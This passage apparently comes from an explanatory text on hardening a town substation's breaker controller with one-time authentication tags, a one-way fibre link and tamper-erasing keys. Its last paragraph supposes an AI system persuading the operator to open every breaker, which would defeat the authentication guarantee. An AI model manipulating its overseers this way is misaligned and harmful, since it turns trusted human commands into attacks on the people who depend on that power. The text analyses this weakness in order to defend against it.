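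The one-time tags need little key material. With a prime close to 2¹²⁸, each command uses 32 bytes of key. At ten commands an hour, a year's supply is 2.8 megabytes, which a technician could deliver on a memory card. A rival that sent a million forged commands a second for a year would have about one chance in 10²⁵ of getting one accepted. Neither a quantum computer nor a better algorithm would help it, so the guarantee no longer needs the 2032 expiry date for signatures. But each command should include the time, because a rival could hold back a genuine command and deliver it later.

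The engineers can build the one-way link by putting a light source at the substation's end of a fibre and a detector at the other. The factory's energy agent still gets its load data, but neither it nor anyone else can send messages to the data service.

If each original assumption had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, these changes would reduce the upper limit on δ from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, plus the engineers' allowance for the new assumptions. That allowance may not be small, because the old controller held only a public key, which can't sign commands, while the new one stores the same secret keys as the control room. Anyone who copies its memory can forge commands until the keys run out. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest devices that erase their keys when they detect tampering, but they acknowledge that attackers could trigger this deliberately to disable a device. The staff would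 then have to work the breakers by hand until a technician brought new keys.

The redesign also does not protect against persuasion. If an AI system convinces the operator to open every breaker, her commands will carry valid tags and the controller will execute them. The specification requires only that the control room issue each command, so the town could lose its power while the guarantee still holds. The hardware limit of one breaker an hour would still contain the damage, as long as nobody could get into the cabinet and remove it.
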